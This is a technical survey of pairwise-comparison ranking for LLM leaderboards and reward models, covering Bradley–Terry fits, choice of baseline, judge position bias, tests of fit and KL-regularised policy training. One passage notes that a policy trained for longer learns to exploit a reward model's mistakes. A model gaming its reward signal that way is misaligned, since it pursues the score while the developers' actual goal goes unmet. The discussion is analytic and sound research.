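With the 800–100–100 split, this means counting each A–B vote once and every other vote eight times. A's weighted wins are 440 + 8 × 60 = 920, and B's are 360 + 8 × 90 = 1,080. B returns to first place, 51 points ahead. Chiang and colleagues prescribed this kind of weighting for Chatbot Arena, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) follows their approach in analyzing Arena votes.

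When earlier results influence which pair comes next, the frequencies change over time. Sargent and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that the platform gave to the chosen pair at that moment. The fitted scores solve

Σ (1/πₜ) × (resultₜ − expected resultₜ) × (direction in which the scores affect pair t) = 0

where the sum runs over all votes and πₜ is that probability. This requires the platform to choose pairs at random, even if some are much more likely than others, and to record the probabilities. If a platform always picks the single most informative pair, every other pair has a probability of zero and the method has nothing to correct with.

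Weighting all pairs equally is also a choice. A company might prefer to weight each pair by how often its customers choose between those two systems, and the same calculation works for any fixed set of weights. It matters that someone chooses the weights and publishes them, instead of letting the comparison schedule determine them.

### Missing and rare pairs

Reweighting can't recover the win rate of a pair that nobody has compared. If judges compare only A with B and B with C, giving those two pairs equal weight still leaves A 35 points ahead of B. If all three pairs were compared and weighted equally, A would rank first only if it beat C more than 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that A would beat C 92% of the time, but the data contain no votes between A and C to test that prediction.

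Adding a few comparisons of the missing pair solves this problem but makes the reweighted ranking noisy. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 comparisons are between A and C and the other two pairs have 495 each. After reweighting, those 10 votes carry a third of the total weight. Even if the other two win rates were known exactly, A would wrongly rank first if it won nine or ten of the 10 votes, which happens about 5% of the time, and would tie with B if it won eight. Without reweighting, the ranking would be much steadier but would settle on the wrong order, with A about 30 points ahead. Each halving of a pair's frequency doubles the variance that the pair contributes to the reweighted fit, so guaranteeing every pair a minimum share at the planning stage is much easier than repairing the shortage afterwards.

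Sargent and colleagues reduce the variance by adding predictions from an AI judge. The judge predicts how people would vote on every pair of systems over a large set of prompts that no person has rated. The method corrects the judge's bias using the difference between its predictions and the actual votes on prompts that people have rated. It also estimates how much to rely on the judge for each pair, and uses only the human votes if the judge is uninformative. In simulations, this reduced the cost of reaching a given precision by up to 53%. But the correction still uses weights of 1/π, so rare pairs need human votes too. They prove that some random sampling has to continue unless the judge is perfect.

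### Which items are in the pool

If the organisers drop C from the leaderboard, A leads B by 35 points instead of trailing by 51, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The order changes because an average over all rivals depends on which rivals are included. This is not a sampling error, and reweighting does not remove it.

Adding items can have the same kind of effect. If we add a second system identical to C and keep all pairs equally frequent, B's lead over A grows from 51 to 101 points, because B is particularly good at beating systems like C and there are now two of them. B's developer could gain from this by releasing a weak system for B to beat.

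Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (*Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, 2025) study this problem for reward models, where near-duplicate answers are common because the same few language models write many of them. They prove that when human judges have different preferences, adding a near-copy of an existing answer can change the standard fit significantly. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others in the data. In the example, counting C and its copy at half weight each brings B's lead back to 51 points. They also tried the method on AI-generated answers to a single prompt, with AI models as judges, and found that copies affected the standard scores much more than the weighted ones.

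This remedy needs a measure of similarity. For texts, the distance between numerical representations of their content is a plausible measure, but whole AI systems have no obvious equivalent. The remedy also doesn't settle whether C should be on the list. Someone has to decide which rivals matter, just as someone has to decide how to weight the pairs.

Copies cause a separate problem even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li et al., 2026) shows that a developer who submits the same system twice gets two scores, each with its own random error from the votes, and can benefit from the higher one. This advantage vanishes as votes accumulate, whereas B's gain from the extra copy of C remains.

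### Different prompts for different pairs

A win rate also depends on the prompts and judges. Suppose A beats C 80% of the time on programming prompts and 40% on writing prompts. With an even mix of the two, A wins 60% of the time, as in the example. But if the platform compares A with C only on programming prompts, perhaps because C's developer offers it as a programming tool, A will win 80% of the votes. Reweighting the pairs leaves that figure at 80%, and A and B come out exactly level.

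If the platform chose the pair after seeing the prompt, it can correct for this by using the probability of choosing that pair for that kind of prompt. The correction works if 90% of the prompts are about programming and 10% are about writing, although the few writing prompts get large weights, but it doesn't work if all the prompts are about programming. Sargent and colleagues assume that prompts keep coming from one fixed population, which would fail if, for instance, a newly added system attracted a different crowd of users.

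The same applies to judges. If specialists compare A with C and the general public compares A with B, part of the difference between the two win rates comes from who voted. When users pick the systems themselves, the probability of each pair being compared may be unknown, so the analyst can't divide by it and has to model how users choose.

### Comparing everything with one baseline

Many automated tests compare every system with the same baseline so that they don't have to compare all pairs. This design is an extreme case of uneven sampling rather than a neutral way around it, because the comparisons are split equally among the pairs that include the baseline and no other pairs are compared.

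The comparison graph is then a star. The Bradley–Terry fit converts each system's win rate against the baseline into a score gap, so the systems are ranked by those win rates. In the example, using A or B as the baseline gives the order A, B, C. Using C gives B, A, C, with B 311 points above A.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much the choice of baseline changes the ranking of models on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions. They used each of 20 language models as the baseline in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models kept the same rank from one ranking to another.

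Part of this reshuffling is probably chance, because a few different verdicts can make closely matched models swap places. But the judge's preferences were also inconsistent in a way that more prompts would not fix. In four groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 4–8% of prompts, for example preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, did so on 21–23%. Some of the inconsistency came from a preference for answers in a particular position, but GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes non-transitive even on prompts where the order of the answers did not affect its choice.

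These cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts and both orders of presentation, but the win rates still did not exactly fit the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the competitors, won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore give GPT-4-Turbo 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. A single discrepancy of that size could be chance, but it illustrates that the choice of baseline can matter even without a cycle between systems, as in the A–B–C example.

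When Xu and colleagues compared all pairs and fitted Bradley–Terry scores, the ranking agreed slightly better with Chatbot Arena's. With both methods corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. This increase is better evidence of agreement with human voters than of which ranking of the judge's own preferences is right.

#### Choosing a baseline

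Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. Each of five AI judges compared every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, for about 866,000 comparisons in total. For each judge, the researchers could then check how closely the ranking from comparisons with a single baseline model matched the ranking from all pairs.

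They measured the match with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Depending on the judge, the best baseline scored 0.13 to 0.19 higher than the worst. With 22 models, the worst baseline therefore put 15 to 22 more of the 231 pairs in the wrong order than the best did. Measured against Chatbot Arena's human ranking, the difference between the best and worst baselines was 0.18 to 0.31. Switching from the worst judge to the best, with all pairs compared, raised τ by 0.18, so the choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge.

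The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, OpenAI's o3 beat all 21 other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the 21 compared with each other. When two randomly chosen models were each compared with o3, the judge gave them different verdicts on only 45% of prompts. The figure was 61% when the baseline was o3 Mini, a middling model.

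This is mainly the loss of precision that the previous section described for lopsided pairs, and more prompts should reduce it. With about 600 prompts, the single-baseline rankings on average agreed with human voters as well as the all-pairs ranking did. The ranking that used o3 as the baseline remained far behind even with all 750 prompts. Misfit would explain this gap, but so would very slow improvement because most prompts are uninformative, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

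No baseline is best for every set of models, because a model that is average among 22 may be the weakest in a group of leading systems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest avoiding models known to be near the top or bottom, then running a small trial to estimate how informative each baseline would be. With 10 prompts and at least three models, their estimates had a correlation above 0.86 with the results from the full test.

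Some tests don't need an outside baseline. Comparing every pair of three systems takes three comparisons per prompt, the same number as comparing each system with a fourth. In a test of whether a new training method improves on an existing one, the existing method is the natural baseline. Win rates against it measure the improvement directly, but they are a poor basis for ranking the other systems against each other.

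## Checking whether one score per item fits the data

The Bradley–Terry fit returns a score for every item even when the model describes the votes badly. In the previous section's example, system A beats B in 55% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 90%. No three scores reproduce those win rates, but nothing in the fitted list shows this. Suppose an analyst has exactly these results from 100 comparisons of each pair. The analyst should check for display-order bias first, because it distorts the win rates that all the later checks use.

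### Display order

Many judges favour whichever answer comes first. To detect this, the analyst gives the judge the same two answers in both orders. An unbiased judge that prefers A 70% of the time when A comes first should prefer B 30% of the time when B comes first. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that for AI judges these two probabilities may not add up to 1. If they are 80% and 50%, the judge favours the first position.

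The usual remedy is to average the results from both orders. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that this removes the direction of the bias but also shrinks the gaps between scores. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, and A's true lead is 200 Elo points, so an unbiased judge would prefer A 76% of the time. The biased judge prefers A 97% of the time when A comes first and 26% when A comes second. The average is 61%, which converts to a lead of only 80 points. For answers of nearly equal quality, the gap shrinks by a factor of

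1 − D²

where D is the judge's chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of picking the second. Here D is 0.8 and the factor is 0.36.

OSCAR gives each judge a sensitivity γ, which measures how strongly quality affects its choices, and a position effect β:

log-odds that the first answer wins = γ × (score of first − score of second) + β

The full model also has terms for the answers' lengths and for whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family. Liu and colleagues applied it to 65,208 judgments from four datasets, each with 10 to 20 AI judges. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked whichever answer came first more than 99% of the time when it saw the same answers in both orders.

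Adding the position effect reduced log loss, a measure of prediction error that penalises confident mistakes heavily, by 14–23% on new prompts. On three of the four datasets, it also changed which three judges seemed least sensitive to quality, so an organiser who drops such judges would have dropped different ones. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts, it moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, which matched the ranking from human votes. The improvement in prediction is well supported, but the evidence about rankings is weaker because it comes from a single swap among six models.

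If every judge and every competitor belongs to one of two model families, the effect of each judge favouring its own family can be impossible to separate from a difference in quality. Adding a judge from a third family solves this.

### Residuals by pair

A residual is a pair's observed win rate minus the rate that the fitted scores predict. In the example, the residuals are +12 percentage points for A against B, −12 for A against C and +12 for B against C. With 100 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a win rate by 4 or 5 points.

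Plotting every pair's residual against its score gap is more useful than averaging the residuals by item, because the residuals always cancel out in each item's total number of wins. If favourites win less often than predicted at all the large gaps, the link function is probably wrong, or some voters are choosing at random. If the large residuals all involve one item, that item probably does unusually well or badly against particular rivals.

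The size of a residual matters as well as its statistical significance. With 100,000 votes on a pair, a residual of half a percentage point is about three standard errors from zero, but few leaderboard readers would care about it.

### Held-out pairs and changed opponents

Residuals understate the problem because the fit has already adjusted the scores to each pair's results. A harder test is to remove every vote on one pair, refit the scores, and predict that pair's result. Removing random votes is a weaker test because the remaining votes on the same pair still inform the prediction. Without the A–C votes, the scores predict 92% for that pair, while the observed share is 60%. The log loss is 1.05 per vote, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50%.

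In one dataset that OSCAR tested, each of the 990 questions compared a different pair of 45 models, so holding out a question also held out a pair. Including the position effect reduced the log loss on this dataset from 0.62 to 0.48.

The analyst can also refit the scores using different opponents. If one score per item is enough, the gap between two items should stay the same, apart from chance, whichever opponents they face. In the example, the direct votes put A 35 points ahead of B, but the votes against C put B 311 points ahead of A. On a real leaderboard, the analyst could fit the scores once against the stronger half of the opponents and once against the weaker half, then look for items whose scores change by several standard errors.

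### Cycles

No ranking can agree with every result in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), but cycles also arise by chance. If three items are equally good and judges compare each pair once, two of the eight equally likely sets of results are cycles. A leaderboard of 30 equally good systems has 4,060 groups of three, so on average 1,015 of them would form cycles.

Data without cycles can still fail to fit the model. The example has no cycles, but it violates strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition that follows from the Bradley–Terry model. Under this condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of those two win rates. The larger rate here is 90%, but A beats C only 60% of the time.

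In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) look for cycles within single prompts. They have an AI model rephrase each prompt, compare all the systems on every version, and discard the versions with too many cycles before fitting the scores. This guarantees fewer cycles in the remaining data, even if the discarded cycles reflected real differences between the answers. An organiser who uses the method should therefore report how many comparisons it removed and also run the other checks on the full data.

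Failing to find significant cycles is weak evidence that an order exists, especially when there are few votes. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead tests the null hypothesis that no consistent order exists, so rejecting it is positive evidence for one. The statistic measures how much less probable the votes become under the closest set of win probabilities that has no consistent order. In the example, the closest such set makes A and C equal, and the statistic is 4.03. The threshold at the 5% level is 4.23 regardless of the number of items, so 100 comparisons per pair are not quite enough. With 120 per pair and the same win rates, the statistic would be 4.83 and the test would confirm an order. The test requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which few leaderboards have.

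### A formal test of fit

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, test the stronger claim that scores explain the results. They work mainly with outcomes that have a size, such as the margin of a win. The null hypothesis is that the expected margin between any two items is the difference between their scores. For votes, the corresponding hypothesis is that the Bradley–Terry model is true, and the statistic is

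R = Σ nᵢⱼ × (observed win rate − predicted win rate)²

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons of items i and j, and the sum runs over all compared pairs. A large R means that the residuals are too big to be chance.

To find out how large R must be to count as evidence against the model, the analyst can simulate votes from the fitted scores many times, refit each simulated dataset, and calculate its R. In the example, R is 4.5, and only 5% of simulated datasets would have an R above about 0.8. The test clearly rejects the Bradley–Terry model, although the same 300 votes were not quite enough for Toyoda's test to confirm an order. With only 10 comparisons per pair, the test would fail to detect the misfit more than half the time.

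The check can detect a violation only if the graph of comparisons contains loops. If the graph is a chain or a star, the scores can reproduce every observed win rate exactly, so R is always zero. The pairs that violate the model must also be among those compared. When some pairs have far more comparisons than others, Singh and Davidov recommend summing only over the well-sampled pairs. In one simulation with 30 items, this raised the chance of detecting a violation from 11% to 68%.

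Their test is much more sensitive than counting cycles. In another simulation, with 30 items and 10 comparisons per pair, it detected a violation 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the classical count of cyclic triples. Part of the advantage came from using margins, which votes don't have. A count that also used margins detected the violation 50% of the time. Singh and Davidov say that the version for votes works in preliminary experiments but doesn't fully account for the data being yes-or-no.

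Makur and Singh designed their test for win-or-lose results. It needs at least two comparisons for each pair it uses. The smallest average misfit it can detect is proportional to 1/√(items × comparisons per pair), so doubling the number of items helps as much as doubling the comparisons per pair. The test also treats "A at home to B" and "B at home to A" as separate kinds of comparison. On one-day cricket matches among eight national teams, it rejected the Bradley–Terry model for most of the periods tested, which they attribute partly to home advantage. Display order has the same effect on AI judgments, which is another reason to deal with it before testing anything else.

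All these tests assume that votes are independent, but judges who assess the same two answers react to the same prompt and the same mistakes. In OSCAR's simulations, 95% confidence intervals that ignored this dependence contained the true value only 83–84% of the time. A test that ignores it will reject the one-score model too easily, so the simulated votes should have the same dependence within prompts as the real ones.

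### Separating scores from cycles

A test can show that one score per item does not fit the data, but it does not measure how much the scores leave out. The Hodge decomposition can measure this by splitting a table of win probabilities into a part that scores can express and a cyclic part that they cannot. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) applies the decomposition to the log-odds of each pair.

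With three items, the analyst goes once around the loop and adds up the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C, and that C beats A. If scores explained everything, the sum would be zero, because

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

In the example, the sum is 0.20 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.99. Dividing it equally among the three pairs gives the cyclic part, and what remains of each pair's value is the score part. The figures in the table are rounded logits.

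| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.20 | −0.46 | 0.66 |
| B beats C | 2.20 | 1.53 | 0.66 |
| C beats A | −0.41 | −1.07 | 0.66 |

The score part puts B 0.46 logits, or 80 Elo points, ahead of A. The cyclic part shifts the comparison towards A by more than that, so A wins their direct comparisons. The cyclic part makes up 26% of the table's total squared size. A table can have a cyclic part without containing an actual cycle, and here the cyclic part is too small to make C beat A.

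The direct votes on A and B put A ahead by 35 Elo points, while the votes comparing each with C put B ahead by 311. These estimates differ by 346 points, which equals the sum of 1.99 logits.

With more than three items, each item's score in the score part is its average log-odds against all the items, counting zero for itself. Every group of three items can contribute to the cyclic part. For fifty systems, the 1,225 pairwise log-odds have 49 dimensions for scores and 1,176 for cycles.

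B leads by 80 points in the score part of the decomposition but by 51 in the Bradley–Terry fit. The two differ because the decomposition minimises squared differences in log-odds, while the Bradley–Terry fit uses maximum likelihood, which finds the win probabilities that best predict the votes. They agree when there is no cyclic part.

In real data, chance always produces some cyclic part, and a pair with a 100% win rate has infinite log-odds. Okahara and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian model that pulls the cyclic part towards zero unless the votes clearly support it. The model can also attribute some of the cyclic part to measured features of each match-up. They tested it on simulations and on records of dominance contests between animals, so its value for AI comparisons is still unknown.

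### When the judges are divided

Disagreement between judges can produce all of these symptoms or none of them. Suppose half the judges always prefer the shorter answer and half always prefer the longer, more detailed one. If they compare a short, a medium and a long answer, every pair splits 50–50. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly and gives all three answers the same score, although no judge considers them equal.

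Here, the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe is each judge's aim, which the model leaves out. The score averages over these aims, and the average may not match what anyone wants. The same happens with A, B and C. When all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted scores rank them B, A, C, an order that only 5% of the judges in the previous section hold.

#### Two populations with identical votes

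*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations of users who compare six models, a to f. No amount of ordinary voting data can distinguish the two populations.

In the first population, 60% of users rank the models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order.

The second population has ten groups of equal size, each with its own ranking of the items. Half of all users rank a first, 30% rank b first and 20% rank c first. Everyone ranks f fourth. For example, one group's ranking is a, b, c, f, d, e, and another's is b, e, d, f, a, c.

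In both populations, all 15 pairs split 60–40 in favour of the model that comes earlier in the alphabet. Any method that uses only win rates therefore gives both populations the same result, and Bradley–Terry ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f. If users try the top three, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the first find only the three models they like least.

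The residuals show that one score per item doesn't fit the data. When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores predict that a beats b about 53% of the time and beats f about 66% of the time, but the true rate is 60% for both. However, the residuals are the same in both populations, so they can't show whether the users form two camps.

Two votes from each user can distinguish the two populations. In the first, everyone who prefers a to f also prefers b to e, while in the second only a third of those who prefer a to f do. A platform that wants to detect camps of users with different preferences should therefore keep an anonymous identifier for each voter and collect several votes from each. Detecting camps is harder when preferences vary by prompt, because the same user may want brevity for one question and detail for the next.

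#### A ranking that represents large groups

Haghtalab and colleagues instead propose a ranking that meets a condition called local stability. For every k, at most 1/k of users should prefer any given model outside the top k to all of the top k. In the first population, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to each of a, b and c, so the top three is unstable. Replacing c with f makes it stable, because the top three then includes every user's favourite.

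The algorithm builds the list in rounds. It chooses models that represent many users well, identifies the users whom those models represent badly, and chooses the next models for them. Each user has to make a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k. The platform has to choose those comparisons as it goes, so the method can't be applied to existing votes.

To test it, the researchers simulated users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They treated the platform's rankings of 20 models in 20 prompt categories as the opinions of 20 clusters of users. When users within each cluster mostly agreed, the Bradley–Terry ranking violated the condition for the top four and top five models. The new rankings satisfied it for any number of top models. Violations are therefore plausible on a public leaderboard, but the simulated users were much more consistent than real ones.

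The simulation is also the main evidence that the method works for short lists. For a single list of k models, the proof shows only that at most about 16/k of users will prefer an excluded model to the whole list. For a top ten, that bound is 160% of users, so it guarantees nothing.

### What to report when the fit is poor

The choice depends on what readers will do with the results.

| Report | What it offers | What it gives up |
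|---|---|---|
| Borda scores | Each item's average win probability against the listed rivals | Predictions for particular pairs, and stability when rivals join or leave |
| Scores from a model with order or context effects | A comparison with the measured biases held equal | Simplicity, and any correction for influences that nobody recorded |
| Separate scores for each prompt type or judge group | A ranking suited to each use | A single winner, and precision, because each list has fewer votes |
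| A locally stable ranking | A shortlist with something for every large group | The link between a high rank and broad approval, and the use of existing votes |
| The full table of win rates | The result for every pair that judges have compared | A ranking, and readability |

In the example, the Borda scores put B first, and only the full table shows that most judges prefer A to B.

Separate scores suit groups that are known in advance, such as programmers and novelists. Haghtalab and colleagues mention a method called Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which calculates scores for each prompt. Smaller groups have noisier scores, and dividing the votes equally among ten groups makes each group's standard errors about three times as large. Score gaps in different groups are also in different units. Dividing the votes helps only if it separates people or prompts for which the scores differ, so the analyst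 should repeat the residual and held-out checks within each group.

A full table for fifty systems is long, and many of its pairs have few votes. Okahara and colleagues suggest two ways to make it readable. One sorts the items into blocks and ranks only the blocks, leaving items unordered where the evidence is weak or the preferences form a cycle. The other draws an arrow between two items only when the data clearly show which is better. In the example with 100 comparisons per pair, this method would draw an arrow from B to C but not from A to B, because 55 wins out of 100 could easily be chance.

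## Training a reward model on pairs

A reward model has to score any response to any prompt, including responses that don't exist yet, whereas a leaderboard scores only a fixed list of systems. Developers use the reward model's scores to pick the best of several responses or to train another language model, called the policy.

The data usually come from the policy itself. It writes two responses to a prompt x, and a judge picks the better one. The result is a triple of the prompt, the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻. The reward model r is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next word, and training adjusts it to minimise the average of

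−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic curve. This is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed, and with a function in place of the list of scores. If r scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in the winner's favour lowers it to 0.13, and a gap of 2 in the loser's favour raises it to 2.13. Each training step pushes the two scores apart with a force proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

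### One comparison per response

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. A typical reward-model dataset with N responses has only N/2 comparisons. Each response appears once, so the comparison graph consists of isolated pairs. If every response had its own free score, the fit would push each winner's score infinitely far above its loser's.

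The fit works because the same network scores every response. It turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the score from that, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of similar responses to other prompts. If responses with a worked example win 760 of 1,000 comparisons against otherwise similar responses without one, the model learns to score them about 1.15 logits higher.

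That gap is an average over pairs that the network treats as alike. Judges may split 76 to 24 on every pair, or they may all prefer the example on 760 prompts and all prefer the other output on the remaining 240. In the second case, the network will learn large gaps in both directions if it can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and a gap of 1.15 everywhere if it can't. The size of a learned gap therefore depends on what the network can distinguish as well as on the judges' noise.

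Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network's estimated reward differences converge to the true differences as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the Bradley–Terry model holds and the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding. Their error bound has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is the win probability, so it is weak for pairs in which one output almost always wins.

### Each prompt has its own zero

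Take any function g of the prompt alone and add it to every score. The loss depends only on

[ r(x, y⁺) + g(x) ] − [ r(x, y⁻) + g(x) ] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

so it stays exactly the same. A leaderboard has one arbitrary constant, but a reward model has one for every prompt. If it gives 4.1 to an answer about tax and 2.3 to a haiku, the labels provide no reason to think that the tax answer is better. Another model could fit them equally well with 5 added to the score of every haiku. A trained network does output definite numbers, but the offset between prompts comes from its starting weights and from how it generalises.

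This is harmless when someone compares responses to the same prompt, but it matters when a developer wants to discard every response that scores below some threshold. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes this problem and adds labels that rate individual responses as good, normal or bad. Training ties each label to its own part of a rating scale. Only some of the data need these labels, and the rest can be ordinary pairs.

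Judges could also compare responses to different prompts, for instance by deciding whether a haiku or a tax answer responds better to its own prompt. Sun and colleagues simulated 40,000 such labels and found that they produced better reward models than the same number of same-prompt labels. However, they tested the models by choosing among responses to the same prompt, so the result does not show that scores became comparable between prompts. The simulated judge was also a reward model, and if it was trained only on same-prompt pairs, its offsets between prompts were arbitrary too.

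### When the gaps matter

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Changing the scores without changing their order does not affect the choice. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

Sun and colleagues argue more broadly that, for optimisation, a reward model only needs to match the true reward up to a monotonic transformation, which can change the gaps between scores but not their order. Accurate win probabilities would then be unnecessary. This led them to a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison without seeing its opponent. With simulated labels, the classifier generally selected better responses than a Bradley–Terry model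 did, although the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. All these tests used best-of-500 sampling, where the argument certainly holds.

It fails for a common way of training the policy. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the model as it was before this stage of training:

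average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy π, the quantity r(x, y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) must be equal for all responses to a prompt, because otherwise moving some probability from one response to another would help. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

The trained policy depends on the gaps between rewards but not on the per-prompt offset, which multiplies every response's probability by the same factor and cancels. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses the same probability and β is 1. If their rewards differ by 1.15, the trained policy chooses the higher-reward response 76% of the time and the other 24%. If the reward model doubles that gap without changing the order, the split becomes 91% and 9%.

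Doubling the gap can reverse which response the policy gives more often. If the better response starts with a probability of 10%, a gap of 1.15 raises it to 26%, while a gap of 2.3 raises it to 53%. Doubling is a monotonic transformation, so order consistency is not sufficient here.

Doubling every reward gap has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who tunes β by looking at the results will correct a uniform stretch without noticing it. But no single β can correct gaps that are too large on some prompts and too small on others. For example, a spelling fix and a medical correction that both win nearly every vote will move the policy equally far unless the labels record how much each improvement is worth. A small β makes the order of the rewards more important relative to the size of the gaps. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1.15 already gives odds of about 100,000 to 1, so doubling it makes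 no practical difference.

#### Slow training from an accurate model

The gaps between scores also affect how fast the policy learns. Policy-gradient training samples responses and makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, each step is tiny, even if the model ranks the responses correctly. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy. They prove that as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3.

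To test this, they took a high-quality reward model as the true reward and made a copy that ranked responses in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on the copy and on several ordinary reward models, after putting all the scores on a common scale. The copy was 100% accurate and had a reward variance of 0.11. The ordinary models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ordered the policy's own responses correctly 59–66% of the time. The true reward still rose significantly more slowly with the copy than with the ordinary models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the ordinary models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

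This advantage is temporary. With longer training on an ordinary reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall, because the policy learns to exploit the model's mistakes. High variance also doesn't help without accuracy. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but not in the true reward. A combination of variance and accuracy best predicted early progress. Its correlation with the gain in true reward after one epoch was 0.94, but only a handful of reward models were tested.

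### How the pairs shape the scores

Some developers save on judging by letting the source of a response decide the label. They take the winner from a strong model and the loser from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues show what a reward model learns from such data. Write p⁺(y) for the probability of drawing y as a winner and p⁻(y) for the probability of drawing it as a loser. If the draws are independent given the prompt, the odds that y is the winner and z the loser, rather than the reverse, are

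p⁺(y) p⁻(z) / ( p⁺(z) p⁻(y) )

and the logarithm of this is a difference between two scores of the form

r(x, y) = ln( p⁺(y) / p⁻(y) )

The Bradley–Terry model therefore fits exactly, but the score measures how typical a response is of the winners' source compared with the losers' source.

Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in 60% of its responses and the weak one in 20%. All else being equal, a response with bullet points scores ln(0.60/0.20) − ln(0.40/0.80) = 1.79 logits higher than one without. If the developer switches to a weak model that uses them in 80% of its responses, the difference becomes −0.98, and the reward model penalises bullet points even though nobody's opinion of them has changed.

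The choice of pairs matters less when a judge labels them. As on a leaderboard, any sufficiently varied set of pairs leads to the same scores with enough comparisons, unless the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

Edited pairs are riskier because the developer creates the winner by improving the loser, so the two are not independent. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may then be wrong for the data. For example, an editor might improve short answers by adding an example, which makes them medium-length, improve medium answers by adding caveats, which makes them long, and improve long answers by condensing them into short ones. If the edited version always wins, medium beats short, long beats medium, and short beats long. With equal numbers of each edit, a reward model that uses only length gives all three lengths the same score and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each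 response, even though the edited one always wins. If the developer had paired the same winners and losers at random, 50% would have been correct. Independence is not strictly necessary, and many edited pairs will cause no cycle, but developers who use them should check the model's fit on pairs of unrelated responses.

### Easy losers, hard losers and coverage

Even when the target scores are fixed, some sets of pairs make them easier to learn. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to margin and connectivity. The margin is the gap between two responses' true scores. Larger margins help because a moderate error in the estimated gap is less likely to reverse the order. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. It depends on the most that two candidate score functions can disagree on the test responses while nearly agreeing on the training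 pairs. For a fixed list of items, connectivity equals the graph eigenvalue λ₂ from the planning stage multiplied by the number of items.

In a synthetic test with 16 possible responses per prompt, each loser was drawn with probability proportional to exp(α × true score). A negative α makes low-scoring ("easy") losers more likely, and a positive α makes high-scoring ("hard") losers more likely. The winners' distribution, p⁺, shifts with the losers' distribution, p⁻, so that the target for ln(p⁺/p⁻) stays the same.

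| α | −16 | −4 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 0.03 | 0.96 | 3.97 | 3.28 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

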